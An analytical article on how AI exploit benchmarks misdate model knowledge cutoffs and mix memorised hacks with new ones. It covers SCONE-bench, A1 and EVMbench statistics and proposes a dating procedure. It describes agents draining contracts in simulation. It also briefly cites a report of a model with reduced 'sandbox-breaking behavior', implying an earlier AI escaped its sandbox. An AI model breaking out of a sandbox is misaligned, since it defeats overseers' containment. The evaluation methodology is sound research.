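On SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a later date boundary than the other models they tested. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used a single boundary for an updated version of the benchmark with 12 newer hacks. Peng and colleagues retested EVMbench with 22 recent hacks added to its audit tasks, using release dates instead of cutoffs.

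| Benchmark | Hacks treated as post-cutoff | Result of checking the dates |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench | after 1 June 2025 for Opus 4.5, after 1 March 2025 for other models | too early for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 |
| SCONE-bench update | reported after 1 January 2026, all models | possible overlap with Opus 4.7's data |
| A1 | after June 2024 for o3 and o3-pro, after January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1; no date for Qwen3 | two hacks fall in o3's cutoff month |
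| CyberChainBench | 2025 or later, all models | too early for at least three models |
| *EvoPoC* | after May 2024 for GPT-5 | four months too early |
| EVMbench retest | after mid-February 2026, all models | sound for the models tested |

The error is largest in CyberChainBench. Huang and colleagues treat 86 of their 541 hacks as later than every tested model's cutoff because the attacks took place in 2025 or later. But they tested Claude Opus 4.7, for which Anthropic gives January 2026 as both the reliable date and the end of training data. They also tested Opus 4.6, which Anthropic trained on data up to August 2025, and GPT-5.2, which has an August 2025 cutoff according to OpenZeppelin's (2026) review of EVMbench. The training data of all three models could include reports of hacks from the first half of 2025.

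Very few of the 86 hacks can be post-cutoff for Opus 4.7. Huang and colleagues accessed DeFiHackLabs on 7 March 2026, so any hack from after the end of January must have happened in the five weeks before that date. For this model, their boundary mostly separates hacks from before 2025 from those in 2025, and both groups fall inside its training period. Their discussion of limitations describes the newer group as cases dated after "each model's knowledge cutoff", but they used a single boundary. Using each model's cutoff would have been a better rule.

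OpenZeppelin's cutoff dates also need checking. It gives May 2025 for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's developer page lists August 2025 as Sonnet 4.6's reliable date and January 2026 as the end of its training data. May 2025 may be the reliable date for Opus 4.6, since that model's training data ends three months later, in August 2025. OpenZeppelin chose audits dated after August 2025 as the part of EVMbench with the least risk of memorization, but some of those audits may fall within Sonnet 4.6's training period.

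*EvoPoC* makes a smaller mistake, but it affects a larger share of the evidence. The paper gives GPT-5's cutoff as May 2024 and lists four successes on later hacks, from June 2024, December 2024, November 2025 and December 2025. OpenAI gives the cutoff as 30 September 2024. The June hack, WIFCOIN, therefore happened before the cutoff, and the December 2024 hack, Pledge, happened about three months after it, not the seven the paper reports. The other three successes are still evidence that the system can exploit hacks GPT-5 had not read about. The list may also have been incomplete under the paper's own rule, because the test set includes a token named Ape Maga, whose hack Gervais and Zhou also date to June 2024.

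Gervais and Zhou list a separate training cutoff for each model where they have one, which is better than using one cutoff for all models, but they give only the month. They count five hacks as later than o3's cutoff of June 2024, but two of them, WIFCOIN and Ape Maga, happened that month. Both would be new to the model if its training data ended on 1 June, but neither would be if it ended on 30 June. The other three hacks are from September 2024, December 2024 and April 2025, so they are later than the cutoff whichever day in June it fell on. For Qwen3, which has no listed cutoff, a tester could use the April 2025 release date instead, but the newest hack in the set is from the same month.

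The SCONE-bench update has a similar problem at the level of days. Cheng and colleagues give 1 January 2026 as the latest knowledge cutoff among the models they ran, but the training data for one of them, Opus 4.7, extends into that month and could include any of the 12 hacks from January. They also select hacks by report date. That is close to the right date for contamination if the report was the first one, but a January report can concern a December attack that others had already described.

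Peng and colleagues used only hacks from after mid-February 2026. The last of their models came out on 19 February, and they ran their tests between 28 February and 8 March. A hack from 17 or 18 February could have preceded that model's release by a day or two, but this would matter only if the developer trained on fresh reports right up to launch. The drawback of such a strict rule is that all 22 hacks had to come from about three weeks.

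### How SCONE-bench's boundary moved

In early reports on SCONE-bench, Opus 4.5 had 17 successes on hacks from after 1 March 2025. Xiao and colleagues now count only hacks from after 1 June 2025 for this model, and report 13 successes out of 20. They still report that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 problems from after 1 March, or 55.8 percent, which implies a total of 34. The earlier result for Opus 4.5 was therefore 17 out of 34.

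Moving the boundary by three months removed 14 of the 34 hacks and raised the success rate from 50 to 65 percent. If Xiao and colleagues recounted the same runs, Opus 4.5 had solved only 4 of the 14 removed hacks. We would expect the opposite if the model had remembered the spring hacks and struggled with the later ones. This evidence is weak, though, because a difference this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time if the removed and remaining hacks were equally hard, and the spring hacks may have been harder.

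The June boundary is still too early. Anthropic gives August 2025 as the end of Opus 4.5's training data, so the post-cutoff group should also exclude hacks from June, July and August. One hack, FPC, accounts for $3.5 million of the $3.7 million that Opus 4.5 took from contracts hacked after 1 June. If FPC falls inside the model's training period, excluding it will remove almost all of the post-cutoff dollar total but only one success from the count.

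The revision did not correct a larger error in the cutoff for Sonnet 4.5. Xiao and colleagues use March 2025, which matches neither of the dates Anthropic gives for the model, January and July. March 2025 is when the training data ends for Opus 4, an older model in the same test, and they may have carried that date over. The error affects WebKeyDAO, a contract that an attacker exploited in March 2025. Xiao and colleagues include it in the post-cutoff part of the benchmark and show a transcript of Sonnet 4.5 exploiting it. Because Sonnet 4.5's training data continued for another four months after the hack, the date does not rule out recall, although the transcript may well show real reasoning about the code.

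The March boundary falls five months after OpenAI's cutoff for GPT-5. Judging by dates alone, GPT-5's successes on those hacks are the least likely of the three models' results to come from contamination. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some contamination risk remains in the 2025 hacks because so much about smart-contract attacks is public.

### Old flaws in new hacks

Even when hacks are correctly split by date, one in the post-cutoff group can have an answer that was already known before the cutoff, because projects copy code and attackers exploit the copies one after another. The best-known attacks of this kind targeted copies of the lending protocol Compound v2.

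On 15 April 2023, an attacker took about $7.4 million from Hundred Finance, one of these copies of Compound v2. The flaw lets an attacker exploit a lending market that has almost no deposits. The attacker inflates the value of a few deposit receipts by donating tokens to the market, borrows against the receipts, and recovers the donation through a rounding error. Security researchers soon published explanations of the attack. Attackers used the same flaw to take about $2.1 million from Onyx Protocol on 1 November 2023 and about $20 million from Sonne Finance on 14 May 2024. Both projects had also copied Compound v2, and both attacks targeted newly added markets.

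Anthropic trained Claude Opus 3 on data up to August 2023. A tester who goes by hack date would class Hundred Finance as pre-cutoff and Onyx and Sonne as post-cutoff. The model cannot have read a postmortem of the Onyx or Sonne attack, but it may have read several accounts of the same flaw in nearly the same code. If it exploited Sonne, that would show it can apply a published attack to a new target, but would be little evidence of whether it can find a flaw that nobody has explained.

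A benchmark that counts all three hacks separately, and two of them as new, gives one published explanation too much influence on the post-cutoff score. Strict rules based on release dates have the same problem. In Peng and colleagues' retest, all or nearly all agents identified the flaw in 6 of the 22 hacks. The researchers associate these 6 with well-known patterns such as missing access controls and reentrancy.

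A builder needs to tell a copied flaw from one that is only of the same general type. One practical test is to run the public script for the older hack against the newer contract on a forked chain, changing only the addresses, amounts and block number. If the script makes a profit, it already solves the new task, and the task should have the script's date. If someone has to work out a new sequence of steps, the older case provides only knowledge of the general pattern, and the newer task can keep its own date.

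Comparing source code or bytecode can help find candidates for this test, but overall similarity doesn't establish whether two contracts share a flaw. They may share most of their code and fail in different places, or share only the short function that contains the flaw. When a builder finds a family of contracts with the same flaw, the simplest treatment is to date the whole family by the first public explanation of the flaw and report the result with and without the later members.

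### A dating procedure

The following procedure uses the reliable cutoff for older hacks and the release date for newer ones, and leaves out the period between them:

1. Record the exact name of the model snapshot and its release date, along with every cutoff the developer gives and the label attached to it. Save a copy of the page, since developers revise these figures.
2. For each task, record when the flawed code went live, when the attack happened, and when the first public description of the flaw appeared. Note separately when a full postmortem or working script became available.
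3. Search for earlier audits of the project and for hacks of contracts that share its code. If an older source reveals the answer, use its date for the first public description.
4. Put a task in the post-cutoff group only if the first public description came after the model's release.
5. Put a task in the pre-cutoff group only if a full explanation or script was available before the reliable cutoff. If the developer gives a single date, use that and allow at least a few months for the report to spread.
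6. Leave the remaining tasks out of the main comparison and report their scores separately.
7. Repeat the comparison with each boundary three months earlier and three months later. A conclusion that changes with the boundary is too fragile to rely on.

For Sonnet 4.5, the excluded period runs from January to 29 September 2025, about eight months, and WebKeyDAO falls inside it. For Sonnet 4.6, it runs from August 2025 to 17 February 2026. These margins are wide, but so are the dating errors in existing benchmarks. *EvoPoC* misdates GPT-5 by four months, and CyberChainBench misdates Opus 4.7 by a year.

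If using the release date as the boundary leaves too few hacks, a tester can use the end of the training data instead. If the developer gives only a month, the tester should use the last day of that month. Adding three months would allow for fine-tuning and errors in the published date. The three months are a judgment, since developers don't publish enough about fine-tuning to calculate a margin. The tester should report results for this larger group of hacks next to those for the group after the release date, so readers can see whether the additional hacks change the score.

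A split also goes out of date when a new model comes out. In a later version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the cutoff date for all four current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, is June 2026. The 22 hacks that Peng and colleagues chose from February and March 2026 were safe for the models they tested, but postmortems of them may now be in the newer models' training data. Builders should publish the dates of each task instead of a pre-cutoff or post-cutoff label, so that testers can compute the split for each model.

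## How agents do on hacks that happened after their cutoff

The strongest agents can exploit many hacks that happened after their models' cutoffs. In SCONE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20, and in a 2026 update Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12. If the dates are right, the models can't have done this by remembering those hacks. But the samples are small and the published scores often pool several models, so it's hard to work out how much memory adds to scores on older hacks.

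### How SCONE-bench counts a success

Xiao and colleagues took 405 contracts on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base from DeFiHackLabs. Attackers exploited 357 of them before 2025. The prompt includes the target contract's source code, token balances and stored values, and details of the exchanges where its tokens trade. The agent has 60 minutes to run commands, edit files and test scripts on the forked chain. It also has a tool that finds the best route for swapping tokens.

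Each model gets eight attempts at each contract and succeeds if any attempt works. This rule, Best@8, makes a large difference for hacks that an agent can exploit only some of the time. An agent with a 10 percent chance on each attempt has a 57 percent chance over eight. The rule also gives a model eight chances to recall a published attack. Xiao and colleagues found that extra attempts added less revenue for recent models than for models from a year earlier.

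A post-cutoff score is reliable only if the harness stops the agent from looking up the hack. Xiao and colleagues describe a sandboxed container with a local copy of the chain, but don't say whether the agent could reach the internet from it. Opus 4.5 scored 13 of 20, far above the 2 of 20 that GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored in the a16z crypto experiment after Park and Gleason cut off its access to later transactions. Differences between the tests could also explain the gap, since the a16z crypto tasks were probably harder, and SCONE-bench gives the agent more information at the start and eight attempts. A tester can check for lookup by inspecting the harness, which Anthropic released in May 2026, or by rerunning the tasks without network access.

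### Pooled scores on old and new hacks

Xiao and colleagues ran ten models on the full benchmark. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, lists them as Llama 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, o3, GPT-5 and five Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5. Together, the models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51 percent. On the 34 contracts hacked after 1 March 2025, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, or 56 percent, and the other seven models exploited no additional contracts.

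If the 207 include those 19, the models exploited 188 of the 371 older contracts, again 51 percent. The older score minus the newer one would then be about −5 percentage points. This difference shows no benefit from memory, but it doesn't measure memory's effect, because a pooled score counts a hack as solved if any model solved it. Each older contract got up to 80 attempts from ten models with different cutoffs. A hack from late 2024 counts as old, although Llama 3 and GPT-4o had already been released by then and had presumably not been trained on reports of it. One model may also have recalled a hack that another worked out from the code, and the pooled score doesn't separate the two cases. The difference is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −23 to 12 points.

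Pooling also affects how fast the agents seem to have improved. Xiao and colleagues report a rise from 2 percent to 55.88 percent in a year on the post-cutoff hacks, but the second figure combines the results of three models. Opus 4.5 alone exploited half of the 34, as Gizmodo reported. Xiao and colleagues selected the 34 by the date of the attack, so some of the code may be much older. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2025) instead described them as contracts deployed after March 2025.

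A proper comparison needs the same model's success rates on older and newer hacks. Xiao and colleagues plot these rates in an appendix, but the only single-model count in their text is for Opus 4.5 on the newer hacks, and Four Pillars complained that they had not said how many of the 405 contracts it exploited alone. Opus 4.5 exploited 17 of the 34 newer contracts, or 50 percent. All ten models together exploited 188 of the 371 older ones, or 51 percent, so Opus 4.5's success rate was at most about 1 point higher on the older contracts. With the later boundary of 1 June 2025, it exploited 65 percent of the newer contracts and at most 50 percent of the older ones, so its rate was at least 15 points higher on the newer ones.

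With so few newer hacks, the comparison could miss a real advantage on the older ones by chance. The confidence interval on the March figures would include an advantage of up to about 18 points. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. But if they were equally hard and Opus 4.5 were solving most old hacks from memory, it should have done clearly better on the old ones.

### How precise the post-cutoff scores are

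The 95 percent confidence interval for 19 successes out of 34 runs from about 39 to 71 percent. The interval for Opus 4.5's 13 out of 20 runs from about 43 to 82 percent, so that result is compatible with a true success rate on such hacks of either 45 or 80 percent.

A margin of error of 10 percentage points either way would require about 100 hacks. SCONE-bench has only 48 contracts from 2025, so collecting that many would take about two years at that rate, and by then developers would have replaced the model several times. The intervals also assume that the dates are right and that the hacks are independent. If several of the 34 hacks share a copied flaw, the true uncertainty is larger.

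### Why dollar totals are less stable

Xiao and colleagues prefer to report how much money the agents took. A pass mark treats all successful runs as equal, but the sums can be very different, and an attacker cares about the sum. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 went on to attack many other contracts with the same flaw.

The dollar total for a whole benchmark, however, depends mostly on one or two hacks. The 19 exploited contracts yielded at most $4.6 million. According to Four Pillars, $3.5 million came from FPC and $685,000 from WebKeyDAO, together about 92 percent of the total. The other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

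Resampling shows roughly how unstable such a total is. Suppose a tester repeatedly draws 34 hacks at random from these 34, allowing repeats. FPC would be missing from 36 percent of the samples, and the total in those would average about $1 million. FPC would appear at least twice in another 26 percent, and the total in those would exceed $7 million. The success count would vary much less.

The confidence band on Xiao and colleagues' revenue chart does not account for uncertainty from the choice of hacks. They resampled the models and kept the hacks fixed, so the band reflects how well a trend line fits the models they tested. Their estimate that revenue doubled every 1.3 months has the same weakness, since another set of hacks could have given a different rate.

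A large dollar total is also weak evidence that the tasks were hard. For the 48 hacks from 2025, Xiao and colleagues compared the money taken in each real attack with several measures of code complexity and found almost no correlation (between −0.02 and −0.10). They conclude that the amount depends mainly on how much the contract held. Balancer, a trading application, lost over $120 million to a rounding flaw in November 2025. One more success on a hack of that size would have multiplied the agents' $4.6 million total by about 27 while raising their number of successes from 19 to 20.

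A tester who reports dollars should therefore give the total with and without the largest hack, along with the number of successes. To compare two agents, the tester could use the median ratio of the amounts they took on tasks both solved. This would preserve the information that Xiao and colleagues care about without FPC determining the result.

### The May 2026 update

For the update, Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic models from the previous year on the 12 newer hacks, again with eight attempts at each. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, $15 million more than the next-best model. The confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 76 to 100 percent.

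The models differ less in how many hacks they solved than in how much money they took. Only Mythos Preview exploited the Makina contract, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited the Truebit contract. Opus 4.7 therefore solved at most 11 hacks, and every other model at most 10. Cheng and colleagues don't give Opus 4.7's count, so it may have solved only one fewer than Mythos Preview, which took about 75 percent more money than the next-highest model.

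Cheng and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's lead largely to its having exploited every contract, but they don't report how much of the $35 million came from Truebit or Makina. If most of it came from Truebit, the revenue ranking mainly reflects which models exploited Truebit and how much they drained from it. Anyone with access to the models can measure the split, because Cheng and colleagues released the tasks and the harness.

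The increase in revenue from $4.6 million in the first version to $35 million in the update is a poor measure of how much agents improved, because the contracts in the second set may have held more money. An average success was worth about $240,000 in the first set and $2.9 million in the second. Comparisons between models on the same 12 hacks are more informative. From these, Cheng and colleagues estimate that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but 12 hacks and a handful of models are a small sample for estimating a trend.

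Mythos Preview solved all 12 hacks, so they can't show whether a later model is better unless the tester counts dollars or allows fewer attempts. Anthropic doesn't seem to have continued the series with its next models. The cyber capability tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, are ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym, Firefox 147 and outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute. SCONE-bench is also not among the five such tests Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 in July, or the four in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September. The September card gives a cutoff of June 2026, so all 12 hacks are probably pre-cutoff tasks for those two models.

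Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November model, Mythos 5.2, rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Because the vulnerabilities were already public, this test has the same contamination problem as one built from DeFiHackLabs, and the article doesn't break down the score by date.

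Help Net Security also reports that on the public version of this model, Fable 5.2, Anthropic's filters block requests to write exploits and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Someone running an exploit benchmark on Fable 5.2 could therefore be scoring Opus 4.8 on at least some tasks while sorting all of them by Fable 5.2's cutoff. The results should record which model produced each answer.

### A1's results by model

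The best source for per-model counts is Gervais and Zhou's paper on their agent, A1. They tested it with six models on 36 hacks from April 2021 to April 2025, running each model twice on every hack, for 432 runs in total. In each run, the model reads the contract's code and state, writes an exploit and tests it on a forked chain. The model then receives a record of whether the exploit made money, which calls it made and where it failed, and can revise it. Each run allows up to five tests.

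The September 2023 hack of the sgETH token shows why the revisions help. The agent's first exploit failed because it lacked permission to create tokens. The second used a flaw to get that permission, but found no buyers for the tokens on exchanges. The third redeemed the tokens through the project's own contract and made 2.36 ETH. A model that remembered the whole attack would presumably not have needed the first two attempts.

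Gervais and Zhou turned off web search, but several of A1's tools take a block number from the agent. Anyone who copies the design should make sure those tools reject blocks after the fork.

In the paper's main result, A1 exploited 17 of the 27 hacks in the VERITE set, or 63 percent. VERITE is a fuzzer, a program that tries many transaction sequences to find a profitable one. Gervais and Zhou could use only the hacks that VERITE's builders had reported as successes, so the set leaves out any hack the fuzzer couldn't solve. Another fuzzer, ItyFuzz, solved 10 of the 27.

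The 63 percent is a pooled score as well, because a hack counts if any of the six models exploited it in either run. Of the 324 individual runs on these hacks, 72 succeeded, or 22 percent. Gervais and Zhou wrongly call the 63 percent a "per-attempt success rate" in their economic model. Four of the 17 exploits also made almost no money. They included these after checking by hand that they involved the right flaw. Under SCONE-bench's minimum profit of 0.1 ETH or BNB, A1 would have succeeded on 13 of the 27 hacks, or 48 percent.

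The table that lists A1's successes leaves out the ten hacks that no model exploited. It gives o3-pro a success rate of 88.5 percent, or 23 of 26 hacks, but the rate on all 36 hacks is 64 percent. All ten happened before the earliest cutoff in the paper, so leaving them out raises only the scores on hacks from before the models' cutoffs. The counts below include these ten hacks. For o3 and o3-pro, the counts exclude the two hacks from June 2024, the month of the models' cutoff.

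| Model | Cutoff in the paper | Older hacks exploited | Later hacks exploited | Successful runs on later hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2024 | 19 of 31 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| o3 | June 2024 | 16 of 31 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 11 of 35 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 7 of 35 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 9 of 35 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
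| Qwen3 | none given | 8 of 36, not split by date | | |

The post-cutoff evidence comes from three hacks: uniBTC, Pledge and Aventa. o3-pro succeeded on 2 of the 3, which gives a confidence interval of about 21 to 94 percent, too wide for a useful comparison with its 61 percent on older hacks. Adding the June hacks would bring the results to 4 of 5 for o3-pro and 3 of 5 for o3, but five hacks are still far too few for that comparison.

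The later hacks are all among the nine that Gervais and Zhou added to the VERITE set. At least one model exploited each of the nine, compared with 17 of the 27 from VERITE. The added hacks were apparently easier for A1, so even in a larger sample chosen the same way, a difference in success rates between older and later hacks would partly reflect where the hacks came from.

The strongest models overall, o3 and o3-pro, failed to exploit Aventa, which was hacked in April 2025, but both Gemini models and R1 succeeded. Gervais and Zhou date those three models to May and June 2025, after the hack, so their later training could in principle have included reports of it. But the best exploit made only $1,125, and a hack that small probably left little text to learn from. With only two runs per model, the difference could also be luck.

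o3-pro, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all exploited SafeMoon, one of the older hacks. None of them took more than 33.5 BNB (about $10,000), whereas the real attacker took about 28,000 BNB. VERITE, which has no training data, also took about $10,000. The models don't seem to have replayed the published attack, though they may have memorized which function was broken. The small sum is only weak evidence against recall, because the prompt asked for a simple strategy and Gervais and Zhou did not design A1 to maximize profit.

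### What a post-cutoff success rules out

GPT-5's exploit of FPC is probably the clearest single case in either benchmark. The attack happened after 1 June 2025, at least eight months after OpenAI's stated cutoff for the model. If that cutoff covers all of GPT-5's training and the agent could not look up the attack, memory of the hack can't explain the result. One such case shows that the agent can exploit a contract without having read about the hack, but estimating how often it can do so requires a larger sample.

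The exploit may still draw heavily on past hacks. Four Pillars points out that DeFiHackLabs is almost the only large public source of working exploit code and is probably in most models' training data. A model could have learned from it the general pattern of taking out a loan, distorting a price and selling at the end, then applied that pattern to FPC without recalling the FPC hack itself.

Xiao and colleagues say that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. Their evidence is that agents succeeded on 19 of 34 hacks. In that test, the harness pointed the agents at contracts that attackers had already exploited, and three models had eight attempts each. A real attacker would first have to find those contracts among millions of others. Xiao and colleagues tested that task separately with a scan of contracts that had no known flaws. Their 34 hacks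 also leave out stolen keys, phishing and any attack without a script in DeFiHackLabs.

An agent's score on new hacks limits how much memory could add to its score on older ones. If an agent exploits 65 percent of new hacks, and the older hacks are equally hard, it should exploit about 65 percent of those without remembering anything, so memory could add at most about 35 points. For an agent that exploits 10 percent of new hacks, memory could add up to about 90 points. A weak agent's score on older hacks therefore needs the most suspicion. To measure how much memory adds, a tester has to run the same model on both groups under the same rules and make sure the two groups are about equally hard.

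## Audit-contest tasks and the retest on new hacks

In their retest of EVMbench, Peng and colleagues ran the same models on older and newer tasks. On flaws from past audits, mostly contests, the best detection rate was 47.5 percent and the best exploit score was 61.1 percent. On 22 hacks that happened after every tested model's release, the best detection rate was 65 percent and no agent succeeded at an exploit. Neither difference measures how much the models relied on memory, because the two sets of tasks differ in much more than their dates.

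### How EVMbench works

OpenAI released EVMbench on 18 February 2026 with Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, and OtterSec, a security firm. Most of the vulnerabilities in it come from audit contests on Code4rena, and a few come from the security review of Tempo, a new blockchain for payments. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* describes some tasks as custom-made from unreleased contracts. The task repositories on GitHub are dated from October 2023 to January 2026.

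In detect mode, one of the benchmark's three modes, the agent reads a project's code and writes an audit report. GPT-5 then judges whether the report identifies each flaw that the human reviewers found. An agent loses nothing for reporting flaws that don't exist, and gets no credit for real ones that the reviewers missed. OpenAI also scores detections by the prize money attached to each flaw. According to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, the ten highest-paid flaws account for about 73 percent of that money, so a model could do well on this measure by remembering a few reports.

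In patch mode, the agent edits the code and passes if the project's original tests still succeed and the exploit fails. In exploit mode, the harness deploys the contracts on an empty local chain and the agent tries to drain them. The harness then replays the agent's transactions and checks the balances. The 16 exploit tasks contain 24 flaws, and the agent gets partial credit for taking some of the money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) notes that some tasks need mock contracts because an empty chain lacks the real contracts on Ethereum.

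At launch, GPT-5.3-Codex had the best exploit score, 72.2 percent. The Decoder reported that the model also repaired 41.5 percent of flaws in patch mode, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate, 45.6 percent. EVMbench concluded that agents have more trouble finding flaws than exploiting or repairing them.

The benchmark has changed since then. The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* gave the total as 120 flaws, but OpenAI's page now lists 117 and an exploit score of 71.0 percent, without explaining the difference. The change in exploit score from 72.2 to 71.0 percent is consistent with the removal of one flaw that GPT-5.3-Codex had fully exploited, since 72.2 percent of 24 points is 17.3 and 71.0 percent of 23 points is 16.3. Anyone comparing a new result with the published scores should check which version of the benchmark produced them.

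### What the canary string protects

EVMbench's builders added a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for to exclude any document that contains it from later training data. OpenZeppelin (2026) describes the string as part of EVMbench's scripts and hints.

OpenAI adapted existing exploit tests where it could and wrote the rest by hand, so some working solutions probably became public for the first time with the benchmark. Those solutions are worth protecting, and the canary can keep them out of later models' training data if developers filter for it and people who copy the files leave it in place.

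Filtering training data for the canary won't remove the original audit reports, because they don't contain it. Code4rena published most of them before EVMbench existed. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 audited repositories date from before August 2025, so models released in late 2025 and 2026 may already have trained on the reports. Filtering later training data can't change those models.

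A tester can also use a canary string to check for contamination. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly been trained on text that contains it. Failure to complete the string doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may still have been trained on every contest report.

In a passage of its announcement about running exploits safely, OpenAI describes the flaws as "historical and publicly documented". The announcement's list of limitations covers the empty chain, transaction timing and the difficulty of judging extra findings, but not training data.

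OpenZeppelin, which sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, made contamination its main criticism. It doesn't claim that memorization explains the scores, and it concedes that a model that has seen a report may not identify the flaw immediately. It recommends that future benchmarks use findings published after the models' training data ends, or undisclosed flaws.

### Four disputed flaws in the newest tasks

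OpenZeppelin's researchers reviewed only the audits dated after August 2025. They judged that four of the flaws EVMbench rates as high-severity are invalid because the attacks don't work. All four are in contracts written for Tempo.

The first supposedly lets an attacker drain a pool by calling its withdrawal function again before the first call has finished. But each nested call still subtracts from the attacker's balance, and since version 0.8, Solidity has reverted any transaction in which such a subtraction goes below zero. Another report relies on a subtraction wrapping around to a huge number, which the same rule prevents. A third describes reusing a signed payment voucher on another Tempo network, although the signature is tied to one chain. In the last, a trader cancels the same order twice to get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the contract rejects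 the second.

If OpenZeppelin is right, detect mode penalizes an agent for reading this code correctly. An agent gains a point if it makes the same mistake as the original report or if its model has memorized that report.

The four flaws could be a large share of the post-cutoff tasks, even though they are only about 3 percent of all 120. If about 36 of the 40 audits are older than the cutoff, about four remain, and they would contain about 12 flaws at the benchmark's average of three per audit. Those four would be the three Tempo projects that OpenZeppelin names and an October 2025 audit of a project called Sequence. None of the 26 agent setups that Peng and colleagues tested found either flaw in Sequence. Restricting EVMbench to its newest tasks might therefore leave one audit that is too hard to distinguish between agents and three with disputed answers.

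OpenAI says it made sure that the flaws in patch mode were exploitable, and Paradigm says every task has an answer key to verify that it can be solved. But in detect mode, the answer key could be just the original report, with no working exploit. If the four disputed flaws appeared only in that mode, perhaps nobody tried to exploit them.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention OpenZeppelin's review. The three flaws missing from the current total could be among the disputed four, but OpenAI's page doesn't connect them. GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited the flaw that was apparently removed from exploit mode, which is some evidence that it wasn't one of the flaws that can't be exploited.

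A new audit finding is less likely to be in a model's training data, but fewer people have had time to check it. By early 2026, developers, rival reviewers and other readers had had about two years to object to a finding from early 2024. OpenZeppelin's review is a good reason to check new findings more carefully, although it doesn't show that they contain more errors, because its researchers didn't check older findings for comparison and all four disputed flaws came from Tempo. With a recent hack, the theft proves that the flaw was real. For an audit finding, a benchmark builder can require a PoC that works on the original code but fails on the repaired code, and have an independent expert review it.

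Invalid tasks can also create false evidence of contamination. If an agent correctly rejects false findings in the newest audits, its score on those audits falls, and the gap between older and newer tasks widens as it would if the agent remembered the older ones.

### The retest on 22 new hacks

Peng and colleagues have an interest in the result too, because Zhou co-founded the security firm BlockSec and Peng did the work as an intern there. They took their 22 hacks from BlockSec's public archive and ClaraHacks, another collection of incidents. Each hack had to involve a confirmed loss, a single serious logic flaw and an attack reproducible in isolation. The source code had to be public or recoverable from the bytecode.

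Detection was still graded with EVMbench's method, with GPT-5 as the judge. In a separate check, GPT-5 wrongly accepted only 3 of 120 reports that had been altered to be incorrect. For exploitation, each agent got one attempt of up to six hours per hack on a forked chain, and passed only if its transactions made a net profit.

The table compares results for five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had custom tools for detection but not for exploitation.

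| Model | EVMbench flaws detected | EVMbench audits with at least one flaw detected | New hacks detected | EVMbench exploit score | New hacks exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 30 of 40 (75%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 58.3% | 0 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 24 of 40 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 61.1% | 0 of 22 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high reasoning | 22.5% | 19 of 40 (48%) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 41.4% | 0 of 22 |
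| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 19 of 40 (48%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | not tested | 0 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5% | 30 of 39 (77%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32.0% | 0 of 22 |

The detection rate rose on the new hacks for four of the five models. If those models had relied heavily on remembered contest reports, the rate should have fallen. But the new hacks have one flaw each, while EVMbench has about three per audit. OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stop after finding one flaw. An agent that finds exactly one flaw in every task would score 100 percent on the hacks and about 33 percent on EVMbench.

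If EVMbench results are counted by audit instead of by flaw, most of the models score lower on the new hacks than on EVMbench. Opus 4.6 found at least one flaw in 75 percent of the EVMbench audits, compared with 65 percent of the new hacks. Counting by audit favors EVMbench, because an audit with several flaws gives the agent several chances, so a fair comparison probably lies between the two counts. The sample of new hacks is also so small that finding 13 of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 47.5 percent, the same as the per-flaw rate on EVMbench.

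Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, finding at least one flaw in 30 of 39 audits but in only 6 of 20 new hacks, a difference too large to be due to chance. Remembering many contest reports would produce this pattern, but so would having tools better suited to audit repositories than to deployed contracts, and a single run can't distinguish the two explanations.

The fall in exploitation is much larger, and partial credit doesn't explain it. Sonnet 4.6 fully solved 9 of the 16 EVMbench tasks and none of the 22 hacks. However, the hacks took more work, because agents on the forked chain had to look up the state of the contracts, obtain the tokens for the attack, deal with outside contracts and end with a profit. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the fall to these stricter conditions. They also mention the lack of hints, but EVMbench's standard exploit scores come from agents without hints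 too.

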